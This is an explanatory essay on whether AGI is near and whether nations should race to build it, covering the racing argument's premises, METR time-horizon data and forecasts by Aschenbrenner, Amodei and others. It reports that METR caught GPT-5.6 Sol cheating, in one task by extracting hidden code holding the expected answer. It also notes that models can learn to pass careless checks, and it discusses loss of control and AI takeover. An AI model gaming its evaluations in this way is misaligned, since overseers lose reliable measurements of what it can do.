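# Is artificial general intelligence nearer than expected, and is building it a race that must be won?

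## What the argument says and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Several companies in the United States and China say they aim to build AGI or something beyond it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which make some of today's frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), have said they expect to get there within a few years. Two disputes follow from that expectation. One is over whether the evidence supports it, and the other is over the racing view, which is that a state or company should speed up its AI development to reach AGI before its rivals do. Some AI executives and some people in Washington hold this view. Its opponents include people who think AGI is very near and people who think nobody is close to building it.

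### The argument in four premises

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the racing view. In *Against racing to AGI*, they reconstruct the argument for it as four assumptions and a conclusion:

1. It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who holds that advantage.
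4. Other actors are racing to AGI already, or probably will.

Therefore one must get there first.

Under premise 2, the contest is winner-take-all, meaning the first to finish gets nearly the whole prize and the others get little or nothing. The argument appeals to self-interest. In a moral version, a democracy should win because the world would be better for it, but that version needs a further claim about how the winner would behave.

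A state could accept all four premises and still prefer an agreement under which nobody builds AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a prisoner's dilemma to explain why proponents of racing think such restraint would fail. If neither of two states races, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Only the order of the numbers matters. Whatever the rival does, racing gives a state a higher payoff (4 against 3 if the rival holds back, 2 against 0 if the rival races), so both race, and both end up worse off than if neither had raced.

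### Where the camps leave the chain

Sceptics about language models reject premise 1. They hold that such models only predict patterns in text and that AGI will need scientific ideas nobody has had yet. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that AGI is "years, if not decades" away. Such sceptics can agree that AGI would bring dominance and still see no reason to hurry now.

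Others think very capable AI may well be coming but deny premise 2. They expect it to spread through the economy as earlier technologies did. Amadori and colleagues call this the replacement doctrine, in which AI takes over many human tasks, perhaps nearly all, while sovereign states, labour and capital remain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe (2023), who conclude from the history of general-purpose technologies that a country is rather unlikely to turn AI advances quickly into military dominance. If that is right, there is no point at which one country wins the race for good. A country that trails in AI loses income and influence, as a country with slow growth does, but it can catch up later, and the leader cannot simply dictate terms to it in the meantime.

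The people who want to slow down accept premise 1 and deny that the conclusion follows. Many of them also accept that AGI would confer enormous power. They dispute the word "controls" in premise 2. Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), identifies an unstated assumption behind the race that AGI will stay under the control of the state that develops it, and argues that it probably will not. Some in this camp want a halt. Others favour pacing, which means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a plan from Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors, some of whom had earlier written *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of a US-China race. The plan would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

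Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start by granting all four premises. They still reject racing, partly because they think a race between both sides would be much worse than proponents of racing allow, and partly because a state that races gives its rival a reason to race too.

Premises 3 and 4 get less attention than they deserve. Whether others are racing is a question of fact, chiefly about China. Premise 3 assumes that a nation wins or loses as a whole, but the winning country's citizens might gain little. Amadori and colleagues point out that a small group controlling a superintelligent system could escape every political check at home, or seize power in what they call a "snap coup".

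One person can fit into more than one of these camps. Amadori and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for all three doctrines they describe: dominance by the first to build advanced AI, loss of control ending in extinction or permanent disempowerment, and ordinary economic replacement.

### What counts as AGI, and when

Writers who give dates for AGI often mean different things by the term. Amadori and colleagues use it for systems that can automate most of the tasks humans perform. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use it for systems at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive capacity and every cognitive domain. The second definition is broader (all tasks rather than most) and sets a higher level (the best people rather than competent ones), and each difference makes the date later.

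Suppose AI can do just over half of all human tasks by 2027 and nine tenths of them by 2031, but doesn't match the best human at the last skill, such as learning an unfamiliar job over many months, until 2045. AGI then arrives in 2027 under the "most tasks" definition, but in 2045 under the "every capacity" definition, which requires even the slowest skill. Two forecasters who agree about every task could therefore give dates for AGI eighteen years apart because they define it differently.

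Real forecasts mix the two scales. Amodei wrote of AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner "across most relevant fields", possibly as early as 2026, which sets a very high level and a moderate breadth. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI within the current US presidential term, while the computer scientist Andrew Ng thought it was many decades off. Some of that gap is surely disagreement about the technology, but it is hard to tell how much until each forecaster has said what would count as AGI.

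The label "AGI" matters less to the racing argument than it seems. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, the race could be for any AI powerful enough to give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, whether or not it met any definition of AGI. Such an AI might lack some human skills entirely.

### Superintelligence and the ideas behind the race

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Some writers use a higher threshold, the combined intelligence of humanity. The idea is about as old as the computer. Muehlhauser (2012) reports in *AI Risk & Opportunity* that Alan Turing argued in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control.

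Modern writers rely on a mechanism that the statistician I. J. Good described in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

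The process is now called recursive self-improvement. AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research better. An intelligence explosion is the rapid, self-feeding rise in capability that this might cause. Good's premises do not establish his claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen. Suppose the first AI researchers take twelve months to build their successors, and every generation works twice as fast as the one before. If each new step is as hard as the last, the generations take twelve months, six, three and so on, and the whole infinite series fits within two years. If each step is also twice as hard as the last, every generation takes twelve months and progress stays steady. The outcome depends on whether research speeds up faster than the problems get harder.

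Good's paper also gives a reason to be cautious about predicted dates. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

Good was the first to describe the intelligence explosion. James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good tend to leave out all or part of two sentences. One is the opening of Good's paper, which claims that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The other calls the machine the last invention humanity need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because he thought international competition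 would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

Much of the argument's present vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) suggested that human brain power is the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. His 2014 book of the same name compared humanity's prospects with those of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. It also defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination".

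The usual comparison is with the few years when only the United States had nuclear weapons. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses it to show the pressure on both sides. A state whose monopoly will soon end has an incentive to use it, and a state that expects its rival to get such a weapon next year must give in or try something desperate first. The United States did not use its monopoly to conquer anyone, which is some evidence that a state with such an advantage won't necessarily exploit it.

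In a comment under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on how a project could gain dominance, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a project with a billion-dollar budget. He noted that even if it became ten thousand times more productive, it would account for only a modest fraction of world output. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised everyone else. Without such speed, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Premise 2 therefore depends heavily on the intelligence explosion, or on something nearly as abrupt.

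### Two meanings of "existential"

Both sides of the race debate call the stakes existential, meaning outcomes that would end or permanently cripple a society or humanity, but they often have different outcomes in mind.

One outcome is domination by a rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* is a main source for the racing view, writes in *The free world must prevail* that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He describes the danger of authoritarian powers getting superintelligence first. The other outcome is human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

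The two dangers call for opposite policies. If the threat is a rival's victory, speed protects whoever is fast enough. But if the threat is a system that nobody can control, speed makes things worse by cutting the time for safety work, and the winner of the race suffers along with the loser. Aschenbrenner sees both dangers, and two sentences after his line about survival he asks whether humanity will avoid destroying itself along the way. Anyone who sees both has to compare them, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark that extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance. Published probabilities can obscure the comparison by combining different dangers. Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation, for example, covers faults in the AI itself, misuse by people and states, and conflict that AI provokes.

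### How developers make a current system

Whether premise 1 is true depends largely on what the present method can achieve. The method starts with next-token prediction, which means training a model to guess the next piece of text from what came before. A token is a word or part of a word. The model is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function with billions or more adjustable numbers, known as parameters. It takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program looks up the token that really came next and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A model that gave the right token a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of about 0.7; at 0.01 the penalty is about 4.6. Over a text of T tokens the average penalty is

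L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it after reading everything before it. The program then nudges all the parameters in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this over trillions of tokens from books, websites and computer code. Nobody writes in rules of grammar or facts about chemistry. Whatever the network comes to hold of such things, it picks up because it helps with the guessing. Amadori and colleagues treat GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, as the turning point that showed how much developers could gain just by making these models larger.

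The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. To turn it into an assistant such as ChatGPT, developers train it further on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and the training program adjusts the main model towards replies that the second model scores highly.

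The next stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task many times, writing out intermediate steps. A program checks the final answer or runs the code against tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Any route to a correct answer counts, including one that no person has written down, whereas in the first stage the model did well only if it matched what a person had written. Developers call models trained this way reasoning models. The technique works best where answers can be checked quickly, as in mathematics and software. It is harder to apply to a legal strategy or a business plan, where nobody can score the result quickly. If the check is careless, the model may learn to pass it without doing the task.

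Finally, developers put the model to work as an agent. Ordinary software gives it a goal and a set of tools, such as a web browser, a file system and a way to run code. The model writes out an action, the software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next action. This repeats until the agent finishes the task or stops without finishing it. The model's parameters normally stay fixed throughout, so what the agent learns during the task lasts only while it remains in the model's input text or in saved notes. Researchers often measure agents by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

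## The case that AGI is close

People who think AGI is close argue mainly from past progress. Developers have found four ways to make models more capable, and each has kept working as they put more money and computation into it. Measured capabilities have grown exponentially. If that growth continues for another few years, AI will do most of the work that skilled people now do at a computer, and people who hold this view think it can continue without a new scientific idea.

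### Four drivers of progress

The oldest driver of progress is scale. When developers train a larger model on more text with more computation, its average penalty on next-token prediction falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. They can fit the curve on small, cheap models and use it to predict how well an expensive one will do. Scale mainly adds breadth, as the model picks up more of every subject its text covers. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that more than a decade of evidence supports the scaling laws. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published figures in November 2026 on how the perplexity of its models had improved over time. Perplexity is another way of expressing the penalty. A perplexity of eight means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

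Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks makes AI better at solving problems, and the most striking results have been in mathematics. Paul Christiano argued in a November lecture that AI had brought more advances in mathematics during October 2026 than there had been in the previous decade, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have since proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

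Developers could expand this kind of training quickly because it started as a small part of their computing budgets. If it takes 1 percent of the budget, they can multiply it by ten and spend only 9 percent more in total. Once it takes half, the same tenfold increase makes the budget five and a half times as large. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, therefore predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

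A trained model gives better answers when it uses more computation at answer time. It can write out a longer chain of reasoning, or it can make many attempts and have a checker pick the best. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on one attempt in five, the attempts are independent, and a program can recognise a correct answer. At least one of ten attempts will then succeed 89 percent of the time. Without a reliable checker the gain is much smaller, because someone still has to work out which answer is right. The method is also expensive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the company's AI use in October, at list prices, at $2,400 a day for the median researcher and $23,000 a day for a researcher at the 90th percentile.

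Agent software gives a model tools and a chance to recover from mistakes. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks agents can complete because it observed that they have more trouble with long sequences of actions than with single steps (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025). A small gain in reliability at each step can therefore make much longer tasks possible. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and any error ruins the task, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9 percent, it has an even chance of completing 693. Software that lets the agent run its code, read the error message and try again helps further, because an error then delays the task instead of ruining it.

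Proponents infer that progress will stall only if all four drivers weaken together. But the drivers are not fully independent, because all four use computing power. Scott Alexander thinks AGI could well arrive early, but his Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* lists a shortage of computing power around 2028 among the reasons it might not.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known evidence of growth is METR's time horizon. To build it, METR's researchers collected tasks, mostly in software, and timed people with the relevant expertise as they did them. The original study covered 170 tasks and 13 models released between 2019 and 2025, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). The researchers combined several sets of tasks because no single test was both easy enough to measure what GPT-2 could do in 2019 and hard enough to challenge a 2025 model. Second Thoughts'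 *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that one set has 66 single-step tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, while another has research problems that can take an expert eight hours. The difficulty of every task is measured by the time a person needs to do it.

The researchers then ran each model on the tasks and recorded how often it succeeded. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and they fitted a logistic curve to the decline. In simplified notation the curve is

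p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a task takes a person, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and b sets how steeply success falls off. The remaining number, h, is the 50 percent time horizon. When t equals h the fraction is one half, whatever the value of b.

If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model completes 80 percent of four-hour tasks, half of 16-hour tasks, and about 9 percent of month-long tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is therefore four hours, a quarter of its 50 percent horizon. These task lengths are the times a person would need. A model may finish a 12-hour task in minutes, so its horizon does not measure how long it can run unattended.

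METR's estimates have risen as follows. Most of them appear in Timothy B. Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the GPT-4 value comes from a table METR published in January 2026.

| Model | Date | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
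| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

From the first row to the last, the horizon doubled about eight times in three years, or once every four and a half months.

The recent values are much less certain than the early ones. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, and it was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. It gave only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

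In June 2026 a different problem, cheating, stopped METR (2026) from giving a robust horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

In METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

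### A second measure

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index places all models on one scale, so a new model can be scored even after older tests have become too easy. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 points, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162.

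Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports that OpenAI measured a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 using its own version of the index. At Epoch's rate, the four points between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra represent a little over three months of progress.

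The index is good evidence that progress has not slowed. It is harder to use it to predict a date for AGI, because its points don't measure a definite quantity, and nobody knows how many points separate GPT-6 Astra from a system that could do nearly all cognitive work. Forecasters use time horizons largely because they at least have a unit that people understand.

### From 16 hours to a month

A common milestone is a time horizon of one working month, which METR counts as 167 hours. Reaching it from 16 hours takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings. METR's January 2026 table implies a doubling every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, counting from spring 2026, the month-long horizon would arrive in about 10 months, in early 2027. At four months a doubling, another common estimate, it would take 13.5 months and arrive around the middle of 2027. At seven months, the average that METR's original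 study found for the years since 2019, it would take 24 months and arrive in spring 2028. METR's first projection, from 2025, was between late 2028 and early 2031.

The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays fixed. Growth may slow as reinforcement learning takes up more of the budget, or it may speed up, because a model that can already plan, test and correct its work might need less improvement to go from one month to two than it did to go from one hour to two. Forecasts are very sensitive to whether doublings get easier. In a note that Longterm Wiki reproduces, Thomas Kwa of METR points out that changing one assumption about this could move one well-known model's date for full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

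A 50 percent success rate is also a low standard for work that nobody checks. If b is 1, reaching month-long tasks at 80 percent reliability takes two more doublings, and the three waits lengthen to about 16, 22 and 38 months. An AI that passed this test would have shown that it can do long software tasks, which is still some way from doing nearly all cognitive work. Second Thoughts raised this objection when readers took the original study as confirmation that AGI would come within five years.

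### Tidy tasks and messy ones

The most serious doubt is about the kind of task METR uses. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, few require the model to conserve a limited resource, and very few punish a single mistake. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the measurements about whether AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. That would follow if none of the progress on tidy tasks carried over to messy work, but evidence from real workplaces now suggests that some of it does.

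Part of that evidence favours Witkin. One task in METR's November update required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two models at the top of its index.

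OpenAI reports that agents are completing more of its research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the share they completed rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents completed 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

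Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data of this sort, that AI can handle far shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart implies, and that the gap is widening. We can roughly check this with the time horizon formula. If we treat OpenAI's two groups of tasks as three-hour and six-hour tasks, and again set b to 1, the 50 percent horizon on real research work is about 0.9 hours in March and between 2.6 and 3.2 hours in October. Naam is right that the horizon is much shorter on real work, since the October estimate is a fifth or less of what METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview several months earlier. But the horizon on real work doubled every four to five months, about as fast as on METR's tidy tasks.

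If that pace of one doubling every four months held, agents could do real research tasks that take a person a working month by autumn 2028, roughly a year and a half later than the same pace implies for METR's tasks. The growth rate is less certain than the level. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. Naam finds that at 80 percent success the horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters' extrapolations predict. Still, the figures suggest that the messiness of real work moves the forecast date back but does not by itself refute the forecast.

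### Who gives which date

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* in October 2026 that he expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. As recently as December 2025, he had said five to ten years. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) includes no formal definition of AGI, but Hassabis has said that today's models fall short of it because they don't keep learning from experience, lose track of information over long tasks, and still make elementary errors of logic. AGI in his sense would presumably have none of these faults, which makes it a demanding standard.

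Amodei uses the term "powerful AI" for AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, and he pictures enough copies of it running to form "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In his 2026 essay he calls this likely if the scaling laws hold for just another year or two, which would mean 2027 or 2028. Sceptics would dispute that the scaling laws will hold that long.

Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecast two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could take over all AI research. The second is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work and so comes close to AGI in the usual sense. Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 every forecaster in the group thought the first would probably arrive in 2027, and that they gave the second a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. They assume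 that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Their biggest single reason was METR's November report, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below half.

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. In November 2026 he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down, according to Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. By superintelligence he means systems much better than humans at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. He reasons that machine learning is similar enough to mathematics for it to see a surge like the one in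 mathematics in October, although he grants that machine learning is messier and depends more on scarce computing power. He also stresses that no quantitative model yields such numbers. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, which reproduces his lectures, he calls any probability of an AI takeover a subjective opinion.

Most of these forecasts give substantial probability to later dates. Christiano's odds put the chance of superintelligence by November 2027 below 50 percent. Alexander, who defines AGI as AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, gives it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027, a 50 percent chance by 2034, and a 25 percent chance of arriving after 2045.

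Hassabis and Amodei run companies that gain from the belief that AGI is near, and Hassabis has acknowledged that he uses some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously. Kokotajlo and Christiano want AI development to slow down, so the same suspicion doesn't apply to them in the same form. But in November both moved to earlier dates, partly because of the same METR report. If the report's estimate for Anthropic is too high, both forecasts lose some of their support.

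## The case for being first

People who hold the racing view mostly accept the forecasts of early AGI and worry about who will have it first. The fullest statement of their case is Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays published in June 2024. OpenAI had fired him that April. He says he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and the company treated this as a leak, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essays, so he has a financial interest in the belief that AGI is near.

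### From automated researchers to superintelligence

The argument starts with labour. A human expert takes decades to raise and train, but once developers have one AI that can do an expert's job, they can run as many copies as their chips can support. Aschenbrenner's *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* estimates how many, assuming that by 2027 AI companies will have computing power equal to tens of millions of Nvidia A100 chips, each costing about a dollar an hour. At the 2024 price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, so thirty million chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that matches the thinking of nearly 200 million people, or about 100 million if companies keep half the chips for experiments. Equating tokens with human thought is crude, but even a tenth of that number would be thousands of times the research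 staff of any AI company.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a similar conclusion from growth rates. It estimates that the cognitive labour AI supplies is growing more than twentyfold a year. Even at half the present rate of improvement, AI's contribution to technology could overtake that of all human researchers and keep growing.

Aschenbrenner expects the copies to work on AI research first, because that job takes place entirely on computers. Better algorithms already cut the computing power needed for a given performance to about a third each year, which compounds to a factor of 100,000 over a decade. He thinks automated researchers could make a decade's progress in a year or less. He assumes that a million times more researchers would speed up progress only tenfold, because they would have to wait for chips to run their experiments. He thinks they could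 still reach that speed by making fewer mistakes, testing ideas on small models, and predicting many results without running the experiment.

Whether the burst would continue depends on the question that Good's argument left open: does research speed up faster than the problems get harder? Aschenbrenner's rough answer can be put as a formula. Let E be the total research effort so far and A the efficiency of the algorithms it has produced, with

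A ∝ Eʳ.

Once AI does the research, more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more researchers, so effort accumulates at a rate proportional to A:

dE/dt ∝ Eʳ.

Growth keeps accelerating if r is greater than 1, but the growth rate falls over time if r is less than 1. Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithms improved about a hundredfold in four years while research effort at a leading company grew perhaps tenfold, which makes r about 2.

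That estimate attributes all the progress to researchers. By Aschenbrenner's own figures, the computing power used to train the largest models also grew about a hundredfold every four years. If part of the progress came from having more chips for experiments, the value of r for labour alone is lower and could be less than 1. Aschenbrenner replies that better algorithms also mean experiments need less computing power, and that a millionfold increase in researchers would produce a very large one-time gain even if the process did not sustain itself. He calls the shortage of computing power the most important bottleneck, and his case for an explosion within a year depends heavily on the assumed tenfold speed-up.

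### How a lead of months becomes dominance

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if algorithmic progress becomes much faster. At today's pace, a developer six months ahead of its rival has algorithms about 1.8 times as efficient. At ten times that pace, the same lead would make them about 300 times as efficient. One side might then have AI at roughly human level while the other had AI far beyond it.

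The rival in this example is still six months behind, however, and will reach the leader's present position in six months if it follows the same path. The gap becomes permanent only if the leader has another advantage that keeps growing, such as more chips, or uses its lead to stop the rival. Amadori and colleagues describe the second possibility as part of the dominance doctrine, in which the leader shuts down every other AI programme by threat or force. Whether a lead would last in practice is a separate factual question, but the racing argument requires it to last only long enough for the leader to act.

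Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate what the leader could do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers, but its weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced. It won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. If superintelligence packed a century of military research into a decade, a lead of two or three years would give a technological advantage just as large.

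Iraq had no nuclear weapons, though, and no country can safely dictate terms to another that can still destroy its cities. Aschenbrenner therefore has to argue that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence too. He suggests that better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, that swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Cyber operations might disable a rival's forces before this hardware existed. These are conjectures about weapons nobody has built, and the leading country would need great confidence in them before risking nuclear retaliation.

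The leader can also gain military power through industry. Once AI can design and run robots, factories can build more factories without waiting for workers. Aschenbrenner thinks growth of 30 percent a year or more is possible. After ten years at 30 percent, a country's economy would be more than eleven times as large as that of a rival that started equal and grew at 2 percent. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) argues more modestly that automation lowers costs across many industries and that the larger economy can pay for a larger military. That argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion, but it gives a rival much more time to respond.

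### What Aschenbrenner's dates assumed

Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He meant AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and he allowed that robotics might take longer. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he projected two trends forward from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Computing power for training was growing about threefold a year, and algorithms were becoming more efficient at about the same rate. His best guess was that together these trends would increase effective computing power 100,000-fold by the end of 2027, within a range of 1,000-fold to a million-fold.

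That is roughly the increase that separated GPT-2 from GPT-4, which he compared to the difference between a preschooler and a bright high-school student. He assumed that another increase of the same size would bring models to the level of the best experts. This assumption rests on the comparison with schoolchildren, not on the trends, which predict only how much effective computing power developers will have.

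He also assumed that developers would remove what he saw as artificial limits on the models, such as their inability to use a computer or to think at length before answering. The reasoning models and agents that followed fit this prediction well. His main worry was that progress might stall because developers were running out of internet text to train on, but he guessed that synthetic data or reinforcement learning would solve the problem.

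In his more cautious timetable, AI speeds up research 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, at least three times a year later, and ten times in 2028 or 2029, with superintelligence following. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which would match the first stage if AI caused the increase. The forecast about China is harder to check against a trend. Aschenbrenner assumed an all-out Chinese effort to build AGI, although in 2024 he was still writing about what would happen once China's leaders recognized AGI's importance.

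### Why it should be a democracy

The arguments so far could persuade the Chinese government as easily as the American one. Proponents add two moral premises to show that an American victory would be good for the rest of the world.

They argue, first, that an authoritarian state with superintelligence could entrench itself permanently. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and informers, any of whom may refuse an order or change sides. Aschenbrenner expects robots to replace them, AI to watch every citizen, and near-perfect lie detection to find the disloyal. A ruler with these tools would have no reason to fear a coup or a popular revolt. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes the same point about human enforcers and cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data to control ethnic minorities.

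The other premise is that a democracy would use the power better. Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are and wants a system that can discover and correct its mistakes. Amodei has made a similar argument for years. Amadori and colleagues quote him as saying that AI companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail", and as hoping for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War. His company says in its 2026 paper that elected governments should be responsible for the most advanced AI and that authoritarian regimes should not have it.

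The first premise makes the second harder to defend. Machines that free a dictator from depending on his police would free an elected president too, and Aschenbrenner himself writes that whoever controls superintelligence could quite possibly overthrow the US government. Proponents can answer that a democracy starts with courts, elections and a free press, so the odds are better there, even if they are not good. That is a persuasive reason to prefer a democracy's victory to a dictatorship's, but it does not establish that either would be better than an outcome in which nobody holds such power.

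### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic expects transformative AI, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses", to arrive by 2028. In its favourable scenario, the United States has closed the gaps in its chip export controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. When an American company makes a large advance, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to strengthen their cyber defences and set rules for AI, and American systems spread through the world economy.

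In the unfavourable scenario, Chinese companies keep their access to American chips by smuggling them or renting time on them in foreign data centres. They also copy American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In the paper's introduction they are "even overtaking America", but in the detailed scenario their models stay a few months behind. China deploys them faster in its economy and armed forces, sells cheap AI to much of the developing world, and uses cyber operations to gain access to critical infrastructure in most countries.

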